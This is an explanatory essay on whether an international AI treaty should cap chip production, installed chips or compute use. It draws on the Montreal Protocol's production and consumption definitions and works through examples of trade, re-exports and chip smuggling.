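# Chip production, installed chips or compute use: which stage an AI treaty should cap

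## From silicon wafer to computation: what a treaty could count

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity of processors to carry out calculations, and modern artificial intelligence (AI) needs a great deal of it. To train an AI model, companies run thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months, processing a body of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Running the finished model for users, called inference, takes further computation. Governments that want to limit AI by treaty can therefore try to limit the hardware or its use.

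An AI treaty could set a numerical limit on the chips that factories make each year (a production cap), the chips that exist or are installed at a given moment (a stock cap), or the computation that chip owners carry out (a use cap). The controlled stage is the point in the chain where the limit applies. Negotiators faced a similar choice in the 1980s over ozone-depleting chemicals, and in the Montreal Protocol they capped both annual production and "consumption", which they defined as production adjusted for trade. No treaty has yet made this choice for AI.

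### Why computing power at all

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the technical inputs to AI into data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, so a government can hardly keep them from a determined developer. Hardware is physical, so a seller or a state can withhold it. It is also hard to hide at scale, since a large training run may need thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. A handful of firms dominate key steps of the supply chain, including chip design, fabrication and the printing of circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. The paper also argues that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify. That claim is stronger for some stages than for others. A factory's records show how many chips it shipped in a given month, but the work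 a chip did that month is recorded only if somebody kept a log.

The same paper lists reasons for caution. Better algorithms and chips make any fixed limit less effective over time, and some narrow models could be dangerous even though they need little compute. Controls also give people a motive to smuggle chips or build a separate supply chain, and close monitoring can expose private or commercial information. For these reasons, Sastry and colleagues would leave small-scale computing out of the rules.

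Whether a treaty should limit computing power, and at which stage, depends on the treaty's purpose. If governments want AI capacity to grow more slowly, annual chip production is an obvious thing to limit. If they fear breakout, meaning a party's rapid move to forbidden activity with capacity it already holds, the relevant quantity is the hardware that party owns on the day it defects, and a limit on new production does not remove hardware it already has. A ban on particular training runs requires monitoring how chips are used, because the same chips can train a forbidden model one month and answer customers' questions the next.

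### From wafer to data centre

Nvidia's H100, a chip launched in 2022, is the usual yardstick for AI hardware and so a convenient example. Nvidia designs it, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it. Production starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. Machines build up layers of circuitry on the wafer and then cut it into logic dies, which are the individual processors. An AI logic die is large, so one wafer yields only a few dozen, and some of those fail testing. An inspector at the factory could count wafers started, wafers finished or working dies, and the three totals would differ.

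The next step is advanced packaging, in which a factory joins the logic die to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The memory sits right beside the die so that it can supply data fast enough to keep the die from idling. TSMC calls its version of the process CoWoS. Other manufacturers make the memory, and their sales figures provide a separate check on how many chips the packaging lines could have finished. The finished package is what people usually call an AI chip or accelerator, a processor built mainly for training or running AI models. A treaty that counts chips would need to define "one chip", because some newer designs put two logic dies in a single package.

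Other firms then mount the chips in servers, commonly eight H100s to a machine, along with ordinary processors and networking equipment. Servers have serial numbers, invoices and customs declarations, so this is a good stage at which to track chips across borders. Up to this stage, a treaty would count a flow, the number of items made or shipped in a period. Once an operator installs the servers in a data centre, the treaty would more naturally count a stock, the number in place on a given date. It would have to specify whether uninstalled chips in a warehouse count. A data centre's power draw also allows a rough check from outside. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them can draw 7 megawatts, excluding cooling and the rest of the server.

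At the last stage, computation, a treaty could measure the number of operations in a single training run, the rate at which a cluster can calculate, or the total computation done in a year. Because none of these is a physical object, inspectors would have to rely on logs, measuring devices or inference from things like electricity use.

### Units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP measures the amount of work done, and FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip can work, just as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed. Writers often use "FLOPS" for either, which would be a serious ambiguity in a treaty. A limit of 10^24 FLOP restricts the size of a job, while a limit in FLOP/s restricts the size of the machine but lets the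 owner run it for as long as he likes.

The rate also depends on the number format. A chip can store each number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. An H100 can do at most about 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and roughly twice that in 8-bit.

Because chips differ so much, analysts often express their capacity in H100-equivalents, with one H100 as the unit. The result depends on the number format used for the comparison, so the format needs to be stated. Suppose a newer chip is twice as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic and four times as fast in 8-bit. It would count as two H100-equivalents in 16-bit but four in 8-bit, and a country near its cap would have an incentive to argue for the lower figure. The unit also leaves out memory size and the speed of the links between chips, both of which affect how well a large cluster trains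 a model.

### Two relations

Production and stock are tied together by simple bookkeeping:

chips next year = chips this year + chips added − chips retired

Retirement means permanent withdrawal from service, through failure, replacement or destruction. Additions to the world's stock of chips come from new production, though a single country's stock also depends on trade. Suppose 10 million chips are in service, with 4 million added and 1 million retired each year. After a year, the stock rises to 13 million. If a treaty halves production to 2 million, the stock still rises to 11 million. A production cap shrinks the stock only when it holds additions below retirements, and it does so slowly. The same calculation can be done in H100-equivalents, which is usually more informative because a retired chip tends to be slower than its replacement.

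A second relation ties the stock to its use:

computation in a period ≤ stock × speed per chip × length of the period × share of capacity used

If the stock changes during the period, the right figure is its average. The share of capacity used is always below one in practice, since chips wait for data from memory and from each other, break down, or stand idle for lack of work. For one H100 at 989 trillion FLOP/s, running at 40 percent of capacity for a year of about 31.5 million seconds, the sum is:

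989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 31.5 × 10^6 ≈ 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP

At full capacity the ceiling would be about 3.1 × 10^22. The gap between those two figures is a problem for anyone who wants to control use by controlling chips, because an owner who improves utilisation from 40 to 60 percent gets 50 percent more computation without buying anything.

The formula gives only total computation. A hundred H100s running for a year at 40 percent utilization produce about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which could be one training run or many millions of answers to users. A cap on the stock of chips therefore limits total computation, but whoever holds the chips decides how much of that total goes into the largest single run.

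### A draft that touches all three stages

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned of extinction risk from AI, published a detailed proposal titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The agreement is meant to halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on an executive council, with other states joining over time.

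The draft's main numerical limits apply to compute use. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. One H100 running at 40 percent utilization would reach the lower threshold in under ten months, and about 80 H100s would reach the upper one in a year. The limits are tight enough to prohibit another training run on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

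To enforce these limits, the coalition would have to locate existing chips through mandatory reporting, supply-chain records, power monitoring, intelligence work, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. It would also track new production to prevent chips from being smuggled out of the system. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, though tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later replace some of the inspections. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could gather more than 16 H100-equivalents, a cluster that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s at 40 percent utilisation pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days but need five years to reach 10^24, or about half that in 8-bit arithmetic. The 16-chip limit therefore does a good deal to protect the upper threshold but little to protect the lower one.

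Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on their absolute number, not their share of the world total. This is their reply to the objection that the draft's search for old chips is wasted effort because new chips will soon far outnumber them. The reply is sound for a treaty aimed at forbidden training runs, because a hidden cluster large enough for such a run stays large enough however many chips others buy, at least until its hardware wears out.

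Breakout is the harder objection, and Scher and colleagues concede much of it. Their draft treaty allows existing chips to remain, so a state that withdrew could quickly start a forbidden training run. They estimate that if the coalition instead decommissioned the chips and the supply chain, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. They kept the chips so that people could continue using today's AI, and they rely on strong verification and a willingness to enforce the treaty. Verification gives warning, but the warning is less useful the more chips the defector already has, and the draft as they describe it doesn't cap the world's total.

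Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, which few other arms-control proposals do. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls about threefold each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 3.7 × 10^22 in three years, which is the yearly output of three H100s. The treaty would have to either keep lowering its thresholds until they covered consumer computers or restrict research to slow algorithmic progress. This progress would also weaken a cap on chip production or installed chips, since each permitted chip could do more every year.

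### The political position in late 2026

The paper admitted that the political will for such an agreement did not exist. Calls for restraint have since grown much louder, mostly from inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if needed (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of development. By the end of the day, all four of the biggest laboratories supported this, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

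President Trump rejected the idea within a day. Speaking in Ireland, he said some guardrails were possible but that he wanted to keep America's lead over China (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026) reports that he dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" at the United Nations on 22 September. Four days later, after a summit with President Xi Jinping, he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Amodei also had doubts about a deal with Beijing, conceding that a verifiable US–China limit may not be achievable (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*).

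The laboratories then signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September to police themselves, and Trump used the occasion to back more data centres (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation with mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, government power to block training, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Two days later, VandeHei and Allen (2026) summarised both plans in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* and found no new laws or real enforcement since September. Neither plan, as they summarise it, gives a figure for chips or computation. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because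 large firms can afford it and start-ups cannot.

VandeHei and Allen also repeat a report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released. If those employees are right, the Scher draft may already be partly out of date, because its limits on use apply to training and assume that nobody has yet trained a model that is dangerous merely to run. Scher and colleagues accept that once such a model exists, a treaty would also need more invasive controls on inference.

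Diplomacy on AI has moved a little but is still a long way from a limit on hardware. At their September summit, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use Britain's G20 presidency to broker a global agreement, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. Burnham's pact would rest on the principle that humans must always control AI, and the US–China channel is for incidents, risks and benefits.

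## How the Montreal Protocol defined production and consumption

The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987, is the closest precedent for a treaty that limits an industrial product at its source. It protects ozone in the upper atmosphere, which absorbs harmful ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which industry had used for decades in refrigerators, spray cans, plastic foam and electronics, break ozone down. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the protocol, recounts in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974. In 1985, he writes, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica was about 40 percent below its level in the 1960s.

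Factories make CFCs, which are often traded before they go into products and eventually escape into the air. Only that last step harms the ozone layer, but the negotiators set their limits near the start of the chain, on production and consumption, and defined both words in unusual ways.

### The two definitions

The treaty's current list of definitions is UNEP's *Article 1* (UNEP is the United Nations Environment Programme). Its core comes down to two lines:

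production = amount made − amount destroyed by approved methods − amount used entirely as feedstock

consumption = production + imports − exports

Feedstock is raw material for another chemical. If a factory turns a CFC completely into something else, the CFC never reaches the air, so it does not count. Recycled material does not count as production either, so a technician who recovers gas from a scrapped air conditioner and resells it uses none of the country's production allowance. "Consumption" measures new supply, so a tonne that sits in a warehouse all year counts as much as a tonne sprayed into the air.

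The original definition, in UNEP's *Article 1* of 1987, deducted only the amount destroyed. The parties added the clauses on feedstock and recycling later.

The deduction for destruction works as a credit. The wording doesn't require the destroyed material to have been made in the same year, so a country that burns 30 tonnes of old CFC-11 can make 30 new tonnes without raising its production figure. If it uses the full credit, the total amount of CFC-11 in the world stays the same. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) records a disagreement over the idea in February 1987. One expert called the term misleading because no technology for destroying used CFCs seemed to exist. Another replied that a credit would encourage somebody to develop one.

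Some of these chemicals destroy far more ozone per tonne than others. Under UNEP's *Article 3*, each party therefore multiplies its tonnage of each substance by that substance's ozone depletion potential and adds up the results within each group. The potential depends on how much of a substance reaches the stratosphere and how efficiently it destroys ozone there. CFC-11 has a value of 1. In April 1987 the negotiators' scientific advisers recommended 0.8 for CFC-113, 0.6 for CFC-115 and 10 for halon-1301, a gas used in fire extinguishers, according to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987). They called several of these values provisional, and warned that a treaty covering only CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common types, would fail if manufacturers switched to close relatives such as CFC-114 and CFC-115.

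Weighting gives a party some freedom to choose which chemicals it makes within a group. For example, it can make 10 tonnes of CFC-115 instead of 6 tonnes of CFC-11. It can't offset extra halon by cutting CFCs, because halons are a separate group with their own limit. The consolidated text of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* allows the parties to revise the weights without a new treaty, by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. In 1995 the parties lowered the weight of methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6, as *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records. For hydrofluorocarbons, which were added later and warm the climate, the parties use global warming potential as the weight.

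The definitions also leave out any chemical inside a manufactured product, unless the product is just a container for transport or storage. A cylinder of CFC-12 that crosses a border counts as an import, but a refrigerator with CFC-12 in its pipes does not. According to UNEP, a working group clarified in March 1988 that "controlled substances" meant substances in bulk. The gas in the refrigerator therefore counts once, in the country where the manufacturer filled it. A country that makes no CFCs and imports them only inside filled refrigerators can have a consumption of zero, even if those refrigerators contain thousands of tonnes.

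Under this rule, customs officers don't have to estimate the grams of CFC in every imported appliance. The rule also settled an argument from a workshop that Benedick chaired at Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1986. UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986) describes the experts' trouble with goods, such as computer chips, that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any. Some experts thought manufacturers could certify how they had made their products. Others thought this would be very difficult and wanted to count the CFCs against the country that made the goods, as the bulk rule does.

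### A worked example

Suppose a country makes two CFCs from the same group, destroys none and uses none as feedstock:

| | CFC-11 (weight 1.0) | CFC-115 (weight 0.6) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made | 100 tonnes | 50 tonnes | 130 |
| Imported | 10 tonnes | 0 | 10 |
| Exported | 40 tonnes | 0 | 40 |

Its production is 130, and its consumption is 130 + 10 − 40 = 100. If it had turned 10 tonnes of the CFC-11 into other chemicals, both figures would be 10 lower.

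Since 1 January 1993, a party has not been allowed to subtract exports to countries outside the treaty. If 20 of the 40 tonnes went to such a country, the party could subtract only the other 20, and its consumption would rise to 130 + 10 − 20 = 120 tonnes. If its consumption limit were 100 tonnes, it would have to cancel the sale or supply 20 tonnes less to its own market.

The negotiators put this rule in the original 1987 treaty, in UNEP's *Article 3*, and gave exporters a little over five years' notice. Without it, a party could have made CFCs for customers outside the treaty and reported low consumption while the gas still reached the atmosphere. The rule also gave importing countries a reason to join, since a party at its limit could supply members more easily than outsiders. Further trade restrictions also encouraged countries to join. According to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable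 Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), the prospect of losing trade in the chemicals was a significant incentive to take part.

According to UNEP, each party reports the data for this calculation within nine months of the end of the year: its production, amounts destroyed, imports, and exports to parties and to non-parties. A cap on production alone would need only the first two.

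### Why the negotiators capped both

If every country belongs to the treaty, one country's export is another's import. Trade then cancels out in the world total:

sum of all consumption = sum of all production

A cap on production in every country would therefore limit the world's supply as tightly as caps on both production and consumption. The consumption cap affects how countries share that supply, which most of the argument in 1986 and 1987 was about.

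The European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, already limited its own production capacity and wanted to cap production alone. In April 1987 its representative argued that CFCs can't be emitted unless they are first produced, and that they affect the stratosphere in the same way wherever they come from and however they are used. He said scarcity would raise prices and push every user towards substitutes, while the market would direct the remaining supply to the most valuable uses. He added that the rules had to be easy for all parties to enforce. Two months earlier, the EC had called the American alternative too complicated to work.

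The United States wanted to cap "adjusted production", defined as production plus imports minus exports minus amounts destroyed. UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986) records that in December 1986 it proposed freezing this figure near its level at the time, then cutting it by perhaps as much as 95 percent. It also wanted the limit to cover the combined weight of all fully halogenated compounds, including halons, whereas the EC initially wanted to control only CFC-11 and CFC-12.

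Benedick describes the EC as the main opponent of action and says its position rested largely on the claims of a few companies, including Britain's ICI, France's Atochem and Germany's Hoechst. He says their main aim was to preserve their market dominance and delay the cost of switching to alternatives, and he recalls finding an official EC instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. Benedick negotiated against the EC, so his account of its motives needs some caution, but the trade figures are consistent with it. Participants at Leesburg noted that the EC exported about a third of its output and had not yet reached its capacity limit. American capacity for CFC-11 and CFC-12 had shrunk by about 30 percent in recent years while European capacity had not, so a limit set by capacity would have left European firms room to increase production.

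A cap on production alone would have favoured the producing countries. Suppose country A makes 90 tonnes, uses 60 and exports 30 to country B, which makes none. If a treaty halves only production, A can make 45 tonnes. It could keep them all for its own industries, which would cut its supply by a quarter and B's to nothing. If the treaty also halves each country's consumption, the world total is still 45 tonnes, but A can use only 30 of them. It can lawfully sell the other 15 only to B, whose consumption limit is 15.

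Importers saw this danger. A delegate at the December session said that a freeze at 1986 production levels would give current producers a monopoly. In February 1987 one expert warned that small countries could face higher prices or shortages if producers cut exports to protect their own users. At Leesburg, some participants instead expected producers to drop low-value uses at home and keep exporting to customers with high-value uses. That is plausible in an open market, but importers would still have depended on their suppliers' prices and on the restraint of the suppliers' governments.

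A cap on consumption alone would have had the opposite weakness. Country A could have expanded its factories to supply buyers with no limit, such as non-parties before 1993 or developing countries with later deadlines. A cap on production prevents that expansion.

The EC gave way in stages. By February 1987 it accepted an import freeze for countries without factories and a study of adjusted production. In April it offered to control both production and imports, though its delegate spoke of "extreme difficulty" in moving any further towards consumption control. At the same session, a smaller group combined Swedish and EC proposals into a formula that would first freeze production and imports separately, then later reduce both production and consumption. The formula won wide support, and the treaty signed in September capped both production and consumption from the start.

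Under the final terms, each party had to hold its consumption of the main CFCs to the 1986 level. Production could rise up to 10 percent above that level, but only to meet the basic needs of developing countries or to let parties shift production between them. The parties later tightened the schedule. From 1994, developed countries could make and consume no more than 25 percent of their 1986 amounts. From 1996, they could make and consume none, apart from essential uses and a shrinking production allowance for developing countries, which ended in 2010.

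Existing producers still kept some advantage. A developed country that made no CFCs in 1986 had a production baseline of zero, but it could switch suppliers or take over part of another party's production allowance. The treaty calls such transfers "industrial rationalization" and permits them as long as the parties' combined production stays within their combined limit. The EC, which had insisted on being counted as a single unit, won a clause letting its members meet their consumption limits jointly.

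Baselines also gave countries a reason to build plants early, and participants at Leesburg observed that talk of a capacity freeze already did so. The treaty dealt with this by using 1986, a year that had already passed, as the baseline, but it made an exception for factories under construction or contract before 16 September 1987. A country could add their output to its 1986 figure if it had provided for them in national legislation before 1987 and finished them by the end of 1990, and if its consumption stayed below 0.5 kilograms per person.

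### Why not cap emissions or particular uses

CFC emissions damage the ozone layer, and several countries wanted to limit them directly. Canada proposed a global emission limit, to be divided among countries by a formula that weighted gross national product at 75 percent and population at 25 percent. Sweden also argued that controls should be based mainly on emissions, so that every country using CFCs would share responsibility.

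Emissions were difficult to measure. At the December 1986 session, several experts said that the delay between making a CFC and releasing it made it impossible to accurately estimate a country's emissions. Another delegation said that governments would have to estimate the CFCs in products already in use and pass many new laws on trade in such products. It concluded that if the matter was urgent, governments should regulate production.

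Canada replied that the delay hardly mattered compared with the time CFCs spend in the atmosphere, and that all CFCs not destroyed would eventually get there. Figures from Leesburg support the first point. A paper by John Hoffman of the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that of 100 kilograms of CFC-11 released in 1987, 84 would remain in the air in 2000 and 56 in 2030. If every kilogram eventually escapes, a government can count the new supply and doesn't need to measure leaks. The American draft did this by defining "emissions" as adjusted production. In February 1987 an expert suggested the word "consumption" for production plus imports minus exports, and the treaty adopted it. This supply figure gave the advocates of emission limits much of what they wanted.

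The parties eventually added emissions to the treaty for one chemical, HFC-23, which is a by-product of making certain other chemicals. Article 3 now includes a calculation of HFC-23 emissions for each facility that generates it. Operators can count leaks, vents and losses from destruction equipment at a known set of factories, but no government could count the emissions from every refrigerator.

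Some countries had already tried limiting particular uses. In 1978 the United States and several other countries banned the sale of non-essential aerosol cans containing CFCs. Emissions fell significantly and demand dropped for a time, but global production began to rise again as industry found new applications, according to the Clinton White House's *Stratospheric Ozone*. At Leesburg a representative of the aerosol industry argued that controlling a single source would not work in the long run. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but what happened after the aerosol bans supports him. Many experts there also thought that regulating uses one by one would be harder and less efficient than an overall limit, under which prices would determine which uses were given up.

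The choice was easier because CFCs had many uses but few producers. Benedick writes that thousands of products and processes used CFCs, while one source cited by the Stimson Center counted only 15 manufacturers of ozone-depleting substances, few enough for an official to visit. Production caps could still fail to bring a safe outcome if they were not strict enough. For the Leesburg workshop, Irving Mintzer of the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, modelled limits on production and limits on aerosol and foam uses. He found that neither, as he modelled them, would stop chlorine from building up.

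### Banks, the stock that the treaty did not cap

A bank is the quantity of an ozone-depleting chemical that people have already made and still hold in equipment, foam or storage. It follows the same bookkeeping as a stock of chips:

bank next year = bank this year + new supply − emissions − amount destroyed

The treaty limits new supply but sets no ceiling on the bank, the gas already held in equipment. Nor does it oblige owners to empty or scrap old equipment. If new supply stops, emissions continue until the bank has leaked away or somebody destroys it. Suppose a country holds 1,000 tonnes in equipment that loses 5 percent of its remaining gas each year. In the first year after production ends, 50 tonnes escape. After ten years about 600 tonnes remain, and after twenty about 360, of which about 18 escape over the next year.

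Figures from the negotiations show how quickly banks were growing. The scientific group's table for April 1987 put world production of CFC-11 in 1985 at about 340,000 tonnes. UNEP's *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments* (1987) estimated emissions that year at 298,000 tonnes. On these figures, about 42,000 tonnes went into banks that year. Both numbers are rough, and the emissions estimate depends on assumptions about how fast each kind of product leaks. For substances that users keep sealed up, a much larger share of production went into banks. For halon-1211, another fire-extinguishing gas, the same documents put production at roughly 10,000 tonnes and emissions at 2,600.

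The negotiators knew that emissions would lag behind the controls. The modellers at the scientific meeting expected a lag of less than ten years, except for halon fire extinguishers and rigid polyurethane foam. Foam turned out to be a large exception, because insulation can stay in a wall or refrigerator for decades and release its gas slowly.

Later estimates of the banks have tended to be larger. In *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions and impacts on the ozone layer and climate* (2020), Lickley, Solomon and colleagues combined production records, leakage rates and atmospheric measurements in a statistical model. They found more CFC-11 and CFC-12 in banks than recent international assessments had suggested. This was enough to explain much of the continuing emissions of both gases, but not a rise in CFC-11 after 2012, which investigators traced to illegal production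 in China. They estimated that if nobody recovers these banks, the gases could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years and add warming equivalent to 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly a quarter of the world's annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels. The size of the banks remains uncertain because nobody registered the equipment when it was new, so researchers have to infer what is left.

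These figures are an upper bound on what was lost by leaving banks alone from 2020 onwards, since no programme could have recovered all the CFCs from old walls and landfills. The loss since 1987 is larger, because much of the original bank had escaped before 2020. But the negotiators could have done little to prevent it. In early 1987 their scientific advisers reported that incineration of CFCs had worked only experimentally and that its cost was unknown. If governments had ordered CFCs to be removed from refrigerators, they could not have reliably destroyed them.

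Because the protocol did not limit banks of CFCs already in equipment, governments did not have to find and register a vast number of appliances, and households could keep their refrigerators until they wore out. Owners could also service old equipment with recycled gas after new production had ended. Most of the protocol's effect still came from its limits on supply. Benedick argues that once CFC makers and users were certain the market would shrink, they developed substitutes sooner and more cheaply than anyone had predicted. The Stimson Center reports that scientists expect the ozone layer to recover by the middle of this century.

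The treaty could tolerate a large bank of unreleased CFCs because each kilogram does damage only when it escapes, and it escapes only once. The bank shrinks as it leaks, which limits the harm it can still do even if nobody intervenes. An installed AI chip, by contrast, can keep computing for as long as it works.

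## Production plus imports minus exports, applied to AI chips

A treaty could carry the ozone formula over to AI chips almost word for word:

consumption = chips made + chips imported − chips exported

Production plus imports minus exports gives the number of chips a country adds to its own supply in a year. A government could calculate it from factory records and customs data without inspecting data centres. But the figure doesn't show which country's companies use the chips, because a chip in Malaysia can train a model for a company in Shanghai.

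### Three invented states

Suppose Maker has the world's only chip factories, Host has cheap electricity and many data centres, and User has AI companies but little room for servers. In the treaty's first year, Maker produces 1,000 chips and exports 900. Host imports 800 of them and User imports 100. User's companies then rent 300 of the chips in Host over the internet. A cloud company from Maker owns 400 of the chips in Host.

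| | Maker | Host | User | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption (where the chips are) | 100 | 800 | 100 | 1,000 |
| By owner | 500 | 400 | 100 | 1,000 |
| By user | 100 | 500 | 400 | 1,000 |

Every row adds up to world production, so an auditor who compares the national figures with the factories' output will find no discrepancy. But the consumption figures are the same for User and Maker, even though User's companies have access to four times as much computing power as Maker's.

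Now suppose the treaty limits each country's consumption to 500 chips. Host must turn away 300, although its own companies use only 500. User can import another 400 and also rent whatever Host will spare.

Renting chips across borders doesn't create new ones, so as long as every country has a limit, the limits together still restrict the world's new supply. A treaty meant to slow AI everywhere could therefore work even if some computing power is attributed to the wrong country. That error would be unacceptable in a treaty between rivals, because each wants to know how much computing power the other has.

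The formula also counts a chip only once, in the year it arrives. If Host kept those 300 chips for its own companies for three years and then leased them to User, neither country's figures would change.

### Dies, packages and servers

A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, may produce a logic die in one country, and a plant in another country may package it with memory. A treaty that counted both the die and the package as production would count the same chip twice. Negotiators could avoid this by borrowing the ozone treaty's feedstock deduction and treating the die as raw material for the package.

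Consumption is the same whichever country the treaty calls the producer. Suppose country A makes 1,000 dies and sends them all to country B, which packages them and exports 900. If the treaty counts dies as the product, and treats a package as one die at the border, A makes 1,000 and exports 1,000, while B imports 1,000 and exports 900. If it counts only packages, A makes nothing and B makes 1,000 and exports 900. Either way, A consumes nothing and B consumes 100. The choice of producer matters more under a production cap, because all 1,000 count toward A's cap in the first case and B's in the second.

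Counting by owner could assign the chip to a third country, C, because a design company there may own the dies throughout. The chip can't be counted by user until someone switches it on.

American export rules already have to deal with the split between the country that makes a chip and the country that designs it. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, set extra checks for foundries and packaging companies. Officials presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless the foundry or packager can show otherwise. In November 2026 the bureau narrowed the ways of overcoming that presumption, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).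 Which ways remain open now depends on where the company that designed and ordered the chip, or its parent company, is based. A trade account, by contrast, would attribute the chip to the country that made it, and the designer's country would appear only if the chip was shipped there.

Servers pose a bigger problem for anyone copying the ozone definitions, which exclude chemicals inside manufactured products. Under that rule, a chip mounted in a server would count where the manufacturer installed it, like the gas in a refrigerator. If Maker put all 1,000 of its chips into servers before exporting 900 of them, its consumption would be 1,000 and Host and User would each report zero, so Host could keep filling its data centres even under a limit of zero.

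Customs officers would have less trouble with AI servers than with refrigerators, because AI servers are expensive, come in far fewer models and hold a known number of chips, which an official can work out from the model number. A chip treaty should therefore count the chips inside servers. The US rule of November 2026 does something similar. According to Morrison Foerster, if the seller knows of a prohibited use, a covered American chip stays under control even after someone builds it into a foreign-made machine, however small a part of the machine it is.

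Negotiators would still have to decide which products to leave out, such as cars with powerful processors. Scher and colleagues' draft covers any chips that could be configured to train or run AI if the total capacity of their cluster is large enough, which avoids drawing a line between AI chips and other chips.

### Re-exports and smuggling

The formula counts declared re-exports correctly but misses smuggled chips. If Host imports 800 chips and re-exports 200 to User, Host's consumption falls from 800 to 600 and User's rises from 100 to 300. If somebody smuggles the 200 instead, Host still reports 800 and User still reports 100. The world total is correct in both cases, so it doesn't reveal the smuggling. Ownership records may not help, because the smuggler can keep a shell company in Host as the owner on paper. Inspectors would have to go to Host and check whether the chips are there.

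Even a physical count can fail. In March 2026, the US Department of Justice announced charges against three people over an alleged scheme to divert "massive quantities" of servers to customers in China. Fox News put the scheme at $2.5 billion, which would buy about 80,000 H100s at 2025 prices. This is only a rough guide to scale, because the sum may cover other equipment and newer, more expensive chips. According to the indictment, the defendants set out thousands of non-working replica servers to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team. An inspector who only counted boxes would have counted the replicas too, so inspections would need to check serial numbers and test whether the machines work.

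In a second case, brought in Florida, the Department of Justice alleges that the defendants moved Nvidia chips to China through other countries using falsified paperwork and fake contracts. Such paperwork makes the trade figures wrong. A treaty body could compare each exporter's records with the importer's. This would reveal a shipment that one side had left out, but not one that both had recorded under the same false destination.

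The authorities also act on suspicion. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and six other entities in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia on a blacklist that prevents them from buying advanced AI chips without a licence. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that the official reason was a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, which is not a finding that they had diverted anything. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

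Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of US technology controls, says Megaspeed is under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. If it did so by renting out chips in Southeast Asia, the customs records could be accurate even though Chinese customers were using the chips. The analysis also relays reports that the Commerce Department paused its inquiry after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the bureau. A treaty that left each exporting government to police its most valuable companies would be open to the same kind of pressure.

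### Owners and users in current data

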